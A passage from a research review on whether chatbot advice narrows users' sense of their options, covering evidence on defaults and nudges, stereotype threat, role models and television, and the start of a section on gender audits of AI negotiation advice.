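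The members had good reason to pay attention, because those moved to a plan that covered their medicines badly cut their drug spending by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for those moved to a better match. Yet members with the best and worst matches differed by only 2.3 percentage points in how often they chose a plan for themselves. This passivity is hard to explain by endorsement or by attachment to the new plan, since a well-informed member would have rejected many of these plans.

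### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are the best-known kind of *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled results on nudges of all kinds, from reminders to rearranged menus, and first reported an average effect of d = 0.45. A correction left 447 results from 212 publications and lowered the average to 0.43. According to *How well do nudges work?*, a summary of the work, defaults and similar nudges had larger effects than those that only change the information people get, and about 15% of nudges may backfire.

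Two replies followed in the same journal in 2022. In one, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data by averaging over several statistical models of publication bias. The average effect fell to 0.04. They also repeated the analysis using only the most precise result from each study, and analysed three types of nudge separately.

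| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information: what people learn about the options | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure: how the options are arranged, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance: help with following through, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

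Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for information and assistance interventions. For structure interventions, which include defaults, the data fitted an effect and no effect almost equally well, but favoured an effect by about three to one when the analysis kept only the most precise results. The paper's title is more categorical than this finding on structure interventions.

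The other reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, by Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, applied three corrections and got average effects of −0.01, 0.06 and 0.08. It stressed that effects vary widely and argued that researchers should find out when nudges work instead of quoting an average. But it named defaults as one of the few exceptions to its scepticism, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

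In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), who write the blog Data Colada, rejected both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the biggest and smallest effects on food choices. The biggest, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that sometimes served larger portions of pasta, and customers who got more pasta ate more. The smallest, d = −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. They argued that averaging the two does not help predict what a new nudge would do. The scientist who ran the pasta study said it involved no nudging.

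Simmons and colleagues had no doubt that defaults work. They pointed out that people are much more likely to be organ donors when that is the default, and argued that the average effect of all nudges therefore cannot be zero unless other nudges backfire badly. They added that researchers may not bother to publish studies of defaults because the effect is so well known. This would lead the literature to understate the effect, whereas publication bias usually overstates effects.

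A September 2026 reanalysis, *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, attributes the near-zero averages to the correction models' assumption that the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published effects are positive and many are close to zero, the models place the centre of the curve near zero and imply that a matching set of negative results went unpublished. The data alone cannot distinguish this symmetrical curve from a lopsided distribution in which most nudges do little, some do a lot and few backfire.

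The reanalysis then averages only the positive half of the critics' own curves, which gives d = 0.26 for one model and 0.44 for the other. These averages are less reassuring than they look, because the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average, even when the whole curve averages zero. A curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, about the spread in the model by Maier and colleagues, gives 0.24. So the figures show that the effects of nudges vary, which nobody disputes. The stronger part of the reanalysis uses a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, and estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat. But it covers all nudges together and gives no separate estimate for defaults.

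None of the critics claims that defaults have no effect. At worst, the evidence is undecided for the group of nudges that includes defaults, and the Medicare results don't depend on any of these corrections.

### What pension defaults add in the long run

An effect on enrolment also may not last. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before, and estimated how much each person had added to their retirement savings by the time they left. Automatic enrolment alone raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic increases alone by 0.2%. The average gain across all nine firms was 0.6% of income, whereas earlier methods would have put it at 2.6%.

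The gap has several causes. Employees without automatic enrolment raised their contributions over time and closed much of the difference. In a larger set of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase. Many left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and those who left a job cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, shares an email that describes this as the "crown jewel" of nudge research losing 76% of its effect.

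Choi and colleagues note that nine firms is a small sample and that a larger one could give different results. Two of the causes they identify, job changes and withdrawals, are specific to American pensions, but catching up is more general. A default can change what people do on the first day and matter much less a few years later, because people without it eventually make the decision on their own.

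### From a form to a piece of advice

Automatic enrolment makes an employee a saver even if they ignore the pension form, but the 34-year-old in the invented conversation won't have children by reading "before the kids arrive" and doing nothing. Most of what makes defaults powerful, including the passivity behind the Medicare results, therefore doesn't apply to the chatbot's assumption.

The easiest option may even be the opposite of what the chatbot advises. For someone with a job offer in another city, staying takes no effort, whatever the chatbot assumes about careers. But reasoning from the list of options in a chatbot's answer still takes less thought than making a new list.

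Endowment also loses most of its effect, since the user owns nothing that they would have to give up. Some effect may remain, because Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which merely labelling a policy as the status quo made it more attractive. A phrase like "when you settle down" might similarly make a settled life the point of comparison, so that staying single looks like a departure. But the user knows their actual situation, which is probably a much stronger point of comparison than a phrase.

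That leaves endorsement, which a chatbot may trigger more strongly than a form does because users have asked for its opinion. They also ask about marriages, careers and house purchases, which most people face only a few times. In one experiment cited in the meta-analysis, defaults worked less well on people who did not trust whoever had set them.

McKenzie and colleagues found that a policymaker's default reveals something about what the policymaker thinks best. An assumption about children in a chatbot's answer, however, may reflect only how often the training text mentions children after marriage. A user who took it as a judgement about their own life would then be mistaking a common pattern in the text for a recommendation.

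The light-bulb experiments suggest that a chatbot's answer could also influence users in a way that doesn't depend on their trust. If the answer begins with the reasons for moving, such as seniority and the chance to buy a house, the user may think of fewer reasons for staying. Participants in those experiments came up with their own reasons, and nobody has shown that a list written by someone else has the same effect. Still, of the findings from research on defaults, this one applies most directly to chatbots, because it concerns the order of people's thoughts rather than what happens when they do nothing.

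The figure of 0.68 is far too high an estimate for the effect of a chatbot's assumption. It includes the effects of ease and endowment, and it compares two defaults that push in opposite directions, whereas the right comparison for a chatbot is between an answer with the assumption and one without it. A rough estimate can start from the 0.32 associated with each extra point of endorsement. If an assumption made in passing counts as one point, and two opposite defaults contribute equally to the gap between them, the effect would be about 0.16. Both conditions are guesses, and the organ donation experiment shows that the two contributions can be very unequal. The effect could also be zero, because an answer mostly changes what people read about their options, and Maier and colleagues put the corrected average for nudges of that kind at zero. For a single answer, anything from nothing to about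 0.15 seems reasonable.

By the conversion that Jachimowicz and colleagues used, an effect of 0.15 would raise the share of people who choose an option from 50% to about 57%, whereas an effect of 0.68 would raise it to 81%. A trial would need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, compared with about 35 for an effect of 0.68. If a trial with a hundred people found no influence on users' choices, it would therefore not rule out a small effect.

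This estimate could be too low for options that an answer leaves out. An opt-out form has to mention the alternative, so everyone in the organ donation experiment knew that they could say no. The invented answer about the promotion never mentions remote work, so it could also reduce the number of options the user considers. Experiments on defaults can't measure this effect, because they show participants both options.

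These experiments also measure what people choose, and seldom what they believe is open to them. Someone randomly assigned to an insurance plan has not come to think that other plans are out of reach. In the pension studies, many people without the default reached a similar savings rate anyway once they reconsidered. People reconsider having children many times, so any effect of one chatbot answer may fade in the same way. That is less likely for the 34-year-old if the employer wants a reply by Friday.

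## Experiments on stereotype threat

An answer can also rest on assumptions about the user's group. Suppose a woman asks about the promotion and a chatbot tells her that many mothers find senior roles hard to sustain. She may reject the remark and still worry that her employer believes it. Critics of stereotyped answers often cite *stereotype threat*, the worry about confirming a negative stereotype of one's group. This worry supposedly lowers performance. If it does, a stereotype could hold back even people who don't believe it.

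### The original experiments

In 1995 the American psychologists Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson defined stereotype threat as "being at risk of confirming, as self-characteristic, a negative stereotype of one's group". They gave Black and white students at Stanford University hard verbal questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study. They told some students that the test measured verbal ability and others that it was a problem-solving task that did not measure ability. After adjusting for the students' earlier scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, they found that Black students did worse than white students when told the test measured ability, but about as well when told it didn't. In another experiment, just asking students to state their race beforehand lowered Black students' scores.

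The adjustment for SAT scores is easy to overlook. Suppose the white students had averaged 50 points more on the SAT, and 50 points usually go with one extra correct answer. Equal adjusted scores would then mean that white students still got one more answer right on average. Removing the threat eliminated only the part of the gap that earlier scores did not predict. Heterodox Academy, an American group that campaigns for open debate in universities, published a critique of the widespread reading that racial gaps vanished once the threat was gone.

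Later researchers proposed that people under threat spend mental effort on suppressing unwelcome thoughts, which leaves less for hard questions. On easy questions they may do better, because they try harder. The stereotype that women are bad at mathematics became the most studied case. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, list several pooled analyses with average losses between d = 0.24 and d = 0.48. But many of the experiments were small, and publication bias may have inflated the averages.

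### Larger tests

Flore and colleagues ran their own experiment with 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14, after a journal had reviewed the plan. They chose conditions that should have favoured an effect: the pupils were high achievers, boys and girls sat the test together in their usual classrooms, and some pupils were explicitly told of the stereotype while others were told it was false. Girls who were told of the stereotype did no worse than the other girls. The researchers also found no effect that depended on the difficulty of the questions, on the girls' anxiety about mathematics, or on how much they cared about the subject or about being a girl. They presented this as a result about Dutch pupils of that age, not about the theory as a whole.

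A second large test repeated a 2005 experiment by Michael Johns, Toni Schmader and Andy Martens, in which women did worse on a mathematics test if the researchers said that it measured gender differences. Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran the experiment in eight laboratories with 1,502 people. Women scored lower than men overall (d = −0.37), but the instructions made almost no difference to women's scores.

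| | Women tested | Effect of the threat on women's scores (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2005) | 45 | −0.82 | −1.45 to −0.18 |
| Replication | 822 | −0.006 | −0.15 to 0.14 |

The original study's small sample explains much of its contrast with the replication. With 45 women in two roughly equal groups, a difference must reach about d = 0.6 to be statistically significant. *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* (Inglis and O'Hagan, 2022) cites an average loss of 0.22 across 47 laboratory studies. If that were the true effect, a result from 45 women would be significant only if it overestimated the effect nearly threefold. The replication's interval excludes an average loss of 0.22 under its own conditions, but not a loss of 0.1.

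The evidence for stereotype threat is also weak for tests that matter to the people taking them. Dolan (2019), in *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*, reports on Oren Shewach, Paul Sackett and Sander Quint's analysis of 212 experiments. Blatant reminders, such as telling women that women usually do worse, had larger effects than subtle ones, but real examiners rarely say such things. In studies that resembled college admission or employment tests, the effect shrank to between negligible and small. Fewer than a tenth of the studies gave participants any extra reason to try hard, so there is less evidence on high-stakes tests than the total suggests. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, describes two studies of real tests in which asking people about their race or gender beforehand had no significant effect.

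The evidence on race, where the theory began, is less settled. Alston, Darity and colleagues gave 18 verbal GRE questions to students at a historically Black university in Texas. Reminding students of the stereotype made no difference, whether the experimenter was a white man or a Black woman. But students there see many successful Black people around them, which might protect them in a way that a mostly white university would not.

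A much larger trial, *PSA005*, should help. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run studies together, set out to test about 2,700 Black students across the United States. Because earlier experimenters had created the threat in so many ways, the team chose three procedures meant to increase it and three meant to reduce it. As results come in, the design assigns more participants to the versions that look most informative. According to *The Challenges and Payoffs of In-Person Big-Team Science*, more than 2,500 students at over 20 universities took part. The trial had not reported results by August 2026, when Eftekhari (2026) wrote in the network's newsletter, *2026-August*, that the team was finishing a draft for its collaborators.

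### A dispute about what the theory claims

The psychologist Mary Murphy, a former student of Steele's and one of the trial's planners, defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026). She argues that critics confuse the experience of stereotype threat with one of its possible results. A woman can worry that people think she is bad at mathematics and still do well on the test, perhaps because she wants to prove them wrong. In Murphy's view, scores fall only if the worry is active, the test is very hard, and something important depends on it, such as a college place or the reputation of one's group. She adds that many failed replications did not meet these conditions.

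Murphy also thinks a procedure from the 1990s may no longer create the threat, because schools and families have learned from the research and now counter the stereotypes. She cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened, along with their effect on test scores, while effects by race persist. As evidence that the experience is real, she points to *How Do You Measure a Threat in the Air?* (2026), which she co-wrote. It introduces a questionnaire about *social identity threat*, the broader worry that others will devalue a person for belonging to a group. Across nine studies with more than 8,500 people, almost every kind of group reported this worry in some situations.

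A comment under Murphy's post, evidently by Steven Spencer, who helped develop the theory, adds two arguments. First, Steele's original article on the idea, in 1992, was about Black students' grades and dropout rates, not test scores. It proposed that Black students would do better in schools that treated them as valuable and promising, so successful programmes of this kind are evidence for the theory. Second, a preregistered analysis that follows the original study's sampling, as Schmader had urged beforehand, makes the eight-laboratory result "much less clear". Spencer had nevertheless reviewed the replication and recommended publishing it.

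Michael Inzlicht, who won an award partly for his research on stereotype threat, now rejects the theory. In *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?*, Inzlicht (2026) wonders when the theory stopped being about gaps in test scores and became about how people feel "in uncomfortable rooms". A harsher, unnamed commenter under Murphy's post quotes the 1995 definition, reads it as a claim that people actually confirm the stereotype, and suggests that anyone studying something else should give it a new name. In a reply to a reader under Inzlicht's essay, a commenter who appears to be Inzlicht also doubts the historical explanation, arguing that stereotypes about boys and mathematics were never very strong and have changed little in decades.

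The definition supports Murphy more than the commenter allows, since being at risk of confirming a stereotype isn't the same as confirming it. But the theory became famous because of the test scores, and Murphy's conditions for an effect on scores have found little support. The Dutch experiment tested for larger effects on harder questions and among girls who cared about mathematics, and found none. In the analysis of 212 experiments, effects were smaller in settings that resembled high-stakes tests, where Murphy's account implies they should be larger. Successful school programmes don't settle the matter, because encouragement may raise grades without reducing any threat.

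*On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the eight-laboratory study, calls for proponents to specify in advance when a stereotype should impair performance. Murphy has now done this in part. If effects by race have persisted, the trial with Black students should find an effect, and social change would be a much weaker explanation for a clear null result in that trial.

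### Choosing a field

Experiments on test scores can't show what users see as open to them, because someone can score just as well after meeting a stereotype and still decide that a field isn't for them. Murphy believes that worries about not fitting in a field influence whether women enter and stay in science, which is more relevant here.

Experiments on job advertisements are closer to the case of chatbots. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, found that advertisements for male-dominated occupations used more stereotypically masculine words, such as "competitive" and "dominant". They then wrote advertisements that differed in this wording. Women found the jobs less appealing when the wording was masculine, even though the advertisements did not mention women, apparently because they expected not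 to belong rather than because they doubted their skills.

Rating a job on paper, as these participants did, is very different from turning down a real one. The match between the wording of real advertisements and who works in an occupation is also ambiguous because, according to *Language in job advertisements*, advertisements can shape who works there, but the people who already work there can also shape the advertisements.

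Other researchers changed the surroundings instead of the wording. *Computing Whether She Belongs*, by Master, Cheryan and Meltzoff, describes two experiments in which a total of 269 high school students considered taking a computer science course in one of two classrooms. One contained *Star Wars* items, computer parts and science fiction books, and the other contained plants, lamps and nature pictures. Girls were more interested in the course when the classroom had the plants, while boys' interest did not depend on the room. The girls' sense of belonging accounted for the difference, even after controlling for worries about negative stereotypes and for how well the girls expected to do. So a girl could lose interest without the worry that defines stereotype threat. One experiment used photographs and the other used only written descriptions, so words were enough to produce the effect.

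Master, Alexander and colleagues later ran three preregistered experiments with 1,053 middle school students. In the first, exposure to the stereotype that girls are less interested than boys in computer science made girls less motivated to enrol, and a lower sense of belonging again accounted for the drop. The project's size and preregistration make it stronger evidence than the classroom studies, but it is not an independent replication, because Master, Cheryan and Meltzoff took part in both projects. Both projects concern girls and a single school subject, and they measured what students said they wanted, not which courses they later took.

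### Stereotyped advice from a chatbot

The evidence gives little reason to expect that a stereotyped remark from a chatbot would lower the score of a woman preparing for a mathematics exam. The effect on Black students' results may be different, but the large trial hasn't reported yet. Neither finding is very relevant to the promotion, since the 34-year-old isn't taking a test.

The studies of belonging are more relevant. A sentence such as "most women at this stage prefer something more flexible" resembles the statement that girls are less interested in computer science, because it describes what a group wants and leaves the user to work out whether they fit. In terms of the *sense of the possible*, the senior job might still come to mind and seem attainable, but no longer seem right for someone like them. This effect is plausible, but we can't estimate its size from these experiments. A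 chatbot's sentence should count for less with a 34-year-old who has worked in the field for years than the statement about girls does with a 12-year-old who has never studied computing and has little to go on except what others say about it. It might count for more if the user asked about a field they had never worked in, as when a male manager asks about nursing and the answer describes nurses only as women.

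Stereotype threat also requires the user to recognise that a stereotype is relevant, and chatbots can give stereotyped advice without any sign of it. Suppose a chatbot answers a woman's question about the promotion with advice on childcare and a man's with advice on negotiating the salary. Each reply may look sensible on its own, and the woman never sees the man's. She has no stereotype to worry about confirming, and perhaps no reason to feel that she doesn't belong, but she may not think of asking for more money.

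## Studies of role models and of seeing other kinds of lives

A woman who gets childcare advice instead of salary advice may still ask for more money if a friend once did. Researchers use *role-model exposure* to mean contact, in person or through media, with someone whose life shows that a choice is possible. Economists have studied it in schools, villages and television audiences. Many of them recorded what people went on to do, whereas most experiments on stereotypes measure only test scores or stated interest.

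### Visits of an hour or less

*How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in 98 high schools around Paris. In the trial, 56 women scientists each made one-hour visits to a few classes. They showed two short videos about stereotypes, then answered questions about their work, pay and family life. The researchers randomly chose which classes in each school would get a visit. In total, 302 classes did and 299 did not. The researchers surveyed the students one to six months later and used official records to see what they studied the following year. The table gives results for girls in their last year of high school who were already on the science track.

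| Girls in the last year, science track | Classes without a visit | Change after a visit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Entered any STEM degree | 28.9% | +2.0 (not significant) |
| Entered a selective STEM programme | 11.0% | +3.1 |
| Entered a male-dominated STEM programme | 16.6% | +3.4 |
| Agreed that more men than women work in science | 71.2% | +12.2 |
| Agreed that women face discrimination in science jobs | 62.4% | +8.5 |
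| Agreed that "women do not really like science" | 7.4% | +4.2 |

The gain in enrolment was about one girl for every two classes, mostly girls who were already good at mathematics. The effects on boys were small and not significant. The difference between the effects on girls and boys wasn't significant either, so the trial doesn't prove that the visits influenced girls' choices more than boys'.

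The visits hardly changed how much girls liked science or how good they thought they were at mathematics, but they improved girls' overall view of science careers by 0.30 standard deviations. More girls also thought such a career could go with a fulfilling family life. The visits seem to have changed girls' *sense of the possible* more in whether they found this future acceptable than in whether they believed they could attain it.

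Girls in their first year of high school also came away with a better view of science careers, by 0.25 standard deviations, but they were no more likely to choose the science track. Breda and colleagues point out that most strong students take that track anyway, because it keeps nearly every degree open, so a visit can change little. Girls who don't choose it may already have ruled science out. In the classes without a visit, only 24% of the girls who didn't choose the track could see themselves in a science job, compared with 87% of those who did. The one-hour visit seems to have changed the decisions of only those girls who were already close to choosing a scientific career.

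The last row of the table shows an unintended side effect. The visitors' slides told students that few women work in science, and some students apparently concluded that this was because women don't like it. Among first-year boys, agreement that women don't like science rose from about 20% to 30%. The most effective visitors made their careers look attractive without dwelling on how few women share them.

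L'Oréal's charitable foundation ran the programme and helped pay for the study, and the visitors who worked for L'Oréal had more effect on girls' entry into selective programmes than the young academics did. The findings therefore call for some caution, especially since the visitors chose their own schools. But the researchers registered the trial, and the enrolment figures come from government records, which the sponsor could not influence.

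A trial at Southern Methodist University in Texas found a larger effect from less contact. Porter and Serra (2020), in *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, randomly selected four of ten introductory economics classes. Two women who had studied economics at the university each spoke to those classes for 15 minutes about their careers. The share of women who went on to major in economics rose by 8 percentage points, from 9%. Most of these additional majors would otherwise have studied humanities. Men's choices did not change, although the speakers never mentioned gender and did not know what the study was about.

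An eight-point effect is large for a half-hour visit, but the visited classes had only about 130 women, so it amounts to roughly ten students. Because there were only ten classes to draw from, the groups also differed at the start. Women made up 38% of the visited classes and 51% of the others. Porter and Serra corrected for this by comparing each class with the same class a year earlier, which helps but cannot rule out a chance difference between cohorts. The effect of about 3 points in Paris is a safer guide to what such visits usually do.

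The choice of speakers may explain part of the difference. Two women majoring in economics interviewed the available graduates from a shortlist of 18 and chose two, looking for charisma as well as an interesting job. Porter and Serra concluded that inspiration, not new information about jobs, probably explains the result. The shortlist included men, but both chosen speakers were women, so the trial didn't test whether a charismatic man might have inspired the female students as well.

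### Growing up with examples nearby

A law passed in India in 1993 reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo, Rohini Pande and Petia Topalova used this in a 2012 study of 495 villages in West Bengal, based on more than 8,000 interviews with adolescents and their parents. Parents usually had lower ambitions for daughters than for sons, and girls usually had lower ambitions for themselves than boys did. Where a woman had led the council for two terms, the gap was about a third smaller among adolescents and also smaller among parents. Girls in these villages had caught up with boys in schooling, and they spent less time on housework.

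Women leaders might also have helped girls in practical ways, for example by improving schools or wells. Beaman and colleagues found no improvement in young women's job opportunities and concluded that the leaders mainly served as role models. But the villagers had lived with a female leader for years, and the parents' idea of a suitable future for a girl changed too. Learning of a new path from a chatbot would not by itself change what a girl's parents think.

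Children's surroundings also seem to influence who becomes an inventor. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and differences in early test scores explained little of the gap. Among children whose families moved to an area with many inventors, those who moved at a younger age were more likely to become inventors. Girls were more likely to patent in a particular technology if they had grown up around women who did so, but growing up around men who did so made no difference.

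Good schools don't easily explain that pattern, because they would help girls in every field. Bell and colleagues attribute it to narrower causes such as role models or networks. A chatbot could teach a girl that women can be chemists, as a neighbour might, but it could not find her a summer job in a laboratory, as a neighbour also might. The records don't show whether role models or networks made the difference. Families also choose where to move, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, even though the comparison by age at moving removes some of the obvious differences between families.

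### Television

In Brazil, people from all social classes watched the same evening soap operas, or *novelas*, made by the network Rede Globo. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) tested whether the small families on screen led women to have fewer children. In 115 novelas, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one, at a time when real families were much larger. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours, so the researchers could compare births in the same area before and after the signal arrived.

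In a 2008 working version of the paper, the Globo signal was estimated to lower a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average. Two more years of education had about the same effect. Births did not begin to fall in an area until Globo arrived. The effect was larger among poorer and less educated women, who had fewer other ways to learn about small families.

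Brazilian women had an average of 5.8 children in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991. Even if every area had started receiving the signal in that period, a 6% reduction would account for only about an eighth of the fall.

Television in general does not seem to explain the effect. A rival network that relied on shows from Mexico and the United States, which Brazilians did not see as realistic portrayals of their society, had no significant effect on births. Parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to name their children after characters in that year's novelas. According to a later draft, the effect on births was strongest among women close in age to the main characters, and in years after novelas about people rising in society. La Ferrara and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because they could not observe who watched what.

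Births fell by 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among women aged 35 to 44, but the researchers found no significant effect among those aged 15 to 24. Women seem to have stopped having children earlier, without starting later. So even after years of watching heroines who mostly had no children, viewers still followed the life script in which a young woman becomes a mother, but they had fewer children after the first.

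In *The Power of TV* (2009), Jensen and Oster followed 180 villages in rural India from 2001 to 2003, during which 21 of them got cable television. In those 21 villages, women reported more autonomy, more girls stayed in school, and births fell, mainly because women left longer gaps between children. Some of the effects were as large as the difference about five years of education normally makes. A systematic review, *Policies and interventions to remove gender‐related barriers to girls' school participation*, notes that dropout fell for girls but not for boys. It adds that Jensen and Oster found some evidence that the cause was seeing life outside the village, but called for more research.

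The effects came within a year or two, much faster than in Brazil, which made some researchers suspicious. According to *The Power of TV*, a page from 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones set out to replicate the study because it contradicted the usual view that such norms are deeply rooted. The design is also a reason for caution, because only 21 villages changed and researchers did not choose them at random. Some of the outcomes are women's answers to survey questions, and women who had watched city life on television may have learned which answers sounded modern. This doubt doesn't apply to school enrolment.

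An American case shows how easily this kind of research can go wrong. MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, a reality show about teenage mothers, began in June 2009, when teenage births were already falling. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the following 18 months, which would be about a quarter of the total decline in that period. Because the show started everywhere at once, they could not compare places with and without it. Instead, they compared areas where young people had watched a lot of MTV before the show with areas where they had watched less.

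This comparison works only if births in the two kinds of area would otherwise have fallen at the same rate. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, tested this by pretending the show had begun in earlier years. Ten of 19 such tests on data from before the real show found a significant effect, often about as large as the one attributed to the show. In their 2018 paper, *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, the estimated effect disappeared once they allowed birth rates to follow different trends according to an area's ethnic make-up or unemployment. In their 2016 reply, Kearney and Levine welcomed the re-examination because policymakers might act on their finding. But since the method often found effects before the show existed, its estimate is weak evidence of the show's influence.

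Jaeger and colleagues list the Brazilian and Indian studies among those with a better basis for comparison, because television reached different places at different times. The Brazilian study also passed the kind of test that the MTV study failed.

### People whom examples do not help

An example can also fail because the person believes it is too late to follow it. In 1997 the psychologists Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda gave some accounting students a newspaper article about an outstanding final-year student. First-year students who read it rated themselves more highly than first-years who had not. The article did not raise final-year students' self-ratings, presumably because they could no longer match the star's record. The first-years' result suggests that one short text can improve how people see themselves, at least that day.

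The similarity between role models and their audience also matters. In 2008, Trang Nguyen ran an experiment in Madagascar in which some schoolchildren and their parents heard speeches from people who had done well through education. Poor children's test scores improved after a speaker who had grown up poor, but not after one from a rich family. In a Texas study, two female speakers had no effect on men, and in American patent records, male inventors had no effect on girls. People can apparently see the success of someone unlike them without finding it relevant to themselves.

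So the people who gain from a role model tend to be those who can still take the path, who see the other person as like themselves, and who were already close to choosing it. This limits what a chatbot's examples could do for the 34-year-old with the job offer. A story about someone who retrained as a nurse might encourage a person who already volunteers at a hospital, but a person who left school early and has never met a nurse socially may not see it as relevant to them.

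### Whether a chatbot's examples could act in the same way

A chatbot has no career or family, so it cannot be a role model as the scientists in Paris were, but it can describe other people. If a user asks about becoming a nurse at 45, it might mention a warehouse manager who retrained, and the user often cannot tell whether that person exists. It might also write the user into a story, as the invented answer about the promotion does when it includes a spouse, children and a house. Novela viewers, by contrast, had to notice for themselves that a heroine's life resembled theirs.

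Novela viewers get far more exposure than people who ask chatbots for advice. Someone who watches an hour-long novela five evenings a week watches 260 hours a year, and Brazilians did this for decades. A user who asks a chatbot for personal advice once a week, and spends three minutes reading each answer, reads for 2.6 hours a year, and most of that text will not be about anyone's life. If the influence of media depends on the hours spent with it, we can learn almost nothing about chatbots from the television studies.

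Short exposure can work, however. Besides the visits in Paris and Texas, Porter and Serra describe a study in Uganda in which students did better in exams after watching one film with a female role model, and experiments in which students read biographies of male or female engineers. Breda and colleagues mention a trial in which a virtual role model on a screen encouraged women to apply for a programming course. These are much closer to a chatbot's answer than a novela is. They also reached people who were about to make a choice. Chatbots often do too, since people who ask them for interpersonal advice are often at a turning point.

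A sentence or two in a chatbot's answer should normally have a smaller effect than these short exposures did. After an hour with a scientist, older girls' aspirations for a science career rose by 0.11 standard deviations, and younger girls' did not rise. Students could also ask the scientist about her salary and her children. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions too, but not from experience.

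A bigger limitation of this evidence is that almost all these studies exposed people to an unfamiliar kind of life, such as a woman running the council or a family with one child, whereas the concern about chatbots is that they keep describing familiar ones. Someone who grew up among married homeowners has already seen plenty of them, so one more in a chatbot's answer should make little difference. The studies therefore give much stronger evidence that unfamiliar examples can widen people's aspirations than that familiar ones narrow them.

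An example of a conventional life could still do harm if it replaces an unusual one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for advice instead of asking an aunt who never married and has moved four times for work. If the chatbot describes only families buying houses, the user misses the aunt's example, but a user who would otherwise have asked nobody loses nothing. None of these studies measured what people would have seen instead of the new example.

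The Brazilian study comes closest to testing the effect of a narrow set of examples, because 93% of the heroines in the novelas had one child or none. Birth rates fell towards the small families on screen. Women may have learned that they could stop at two, which would widen their sense of what is possible, or begun to feel old-fashioned for wanting four, which would narrow it. The census data that La Ferrara and colleagues used contain no information about attitudes that could distinguish between these explanations.

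Husbands, mothers and neighbours watched the same novelas, so a woman who wanted fewer children could assume that the people around her had seen small families too. An unusual choice seems improper partly because of what others will think. A chatbot's answer usually reaches one person, who then has to explain the idea to everyone else. Chatbots are therefore less able to make an unusual life respectable, and probably also less able to make one disreputable.

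The television studies suggest that people with few other examples of how to live are the most open to influence. Effects in Brazil were largest among women with little education and money, and the Indian villages had had little contact with other ways of living. A chatbot user in a similar position should be affected more than one with a wide circle of friends. For that user, the wording around an example may matter as much as the example. A chatbot that says "Few women do this, but some manage it" offers a role model but also points out that women are rare, which led some students in Paris to conclude that women don't like science.

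## Audits that change only who is asking

Unlike a novela, which shows every viewer the same heroine, a chatbot can describe one life to a woman and another to a man. Researchers test for such differences with paired audits, asking the same question and changing only the identity cue. The method comes from labour economics. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of applications from invented people. Employers called back applicants with white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, 50% more often than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The economists had assigned the names themselves, so real differences between applicants could not explain the gap.

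### Negotiating a job offer as a man and as a woman

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, used the method on advice about negotiating a job offer, with 86,000 queries in two studies. They carried out the first study in four steps:

1. They modelled their questions on what mid-level and senior professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. They deliberately said little about the candidate, which left the models room to guess.
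2. They had the candidate state a gender, and also varied the age (35 or 45) and the occupation (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant). This made 12 versions of the question.
3. They collected 6,000 free-text answers, noted the salary each one recommended and extracted 139,151 mentions of things to negotiate.
4. They sorted these mentions into a list of employment terms, partly with software and partly by hand, and compared the answers to women with the answers to men.

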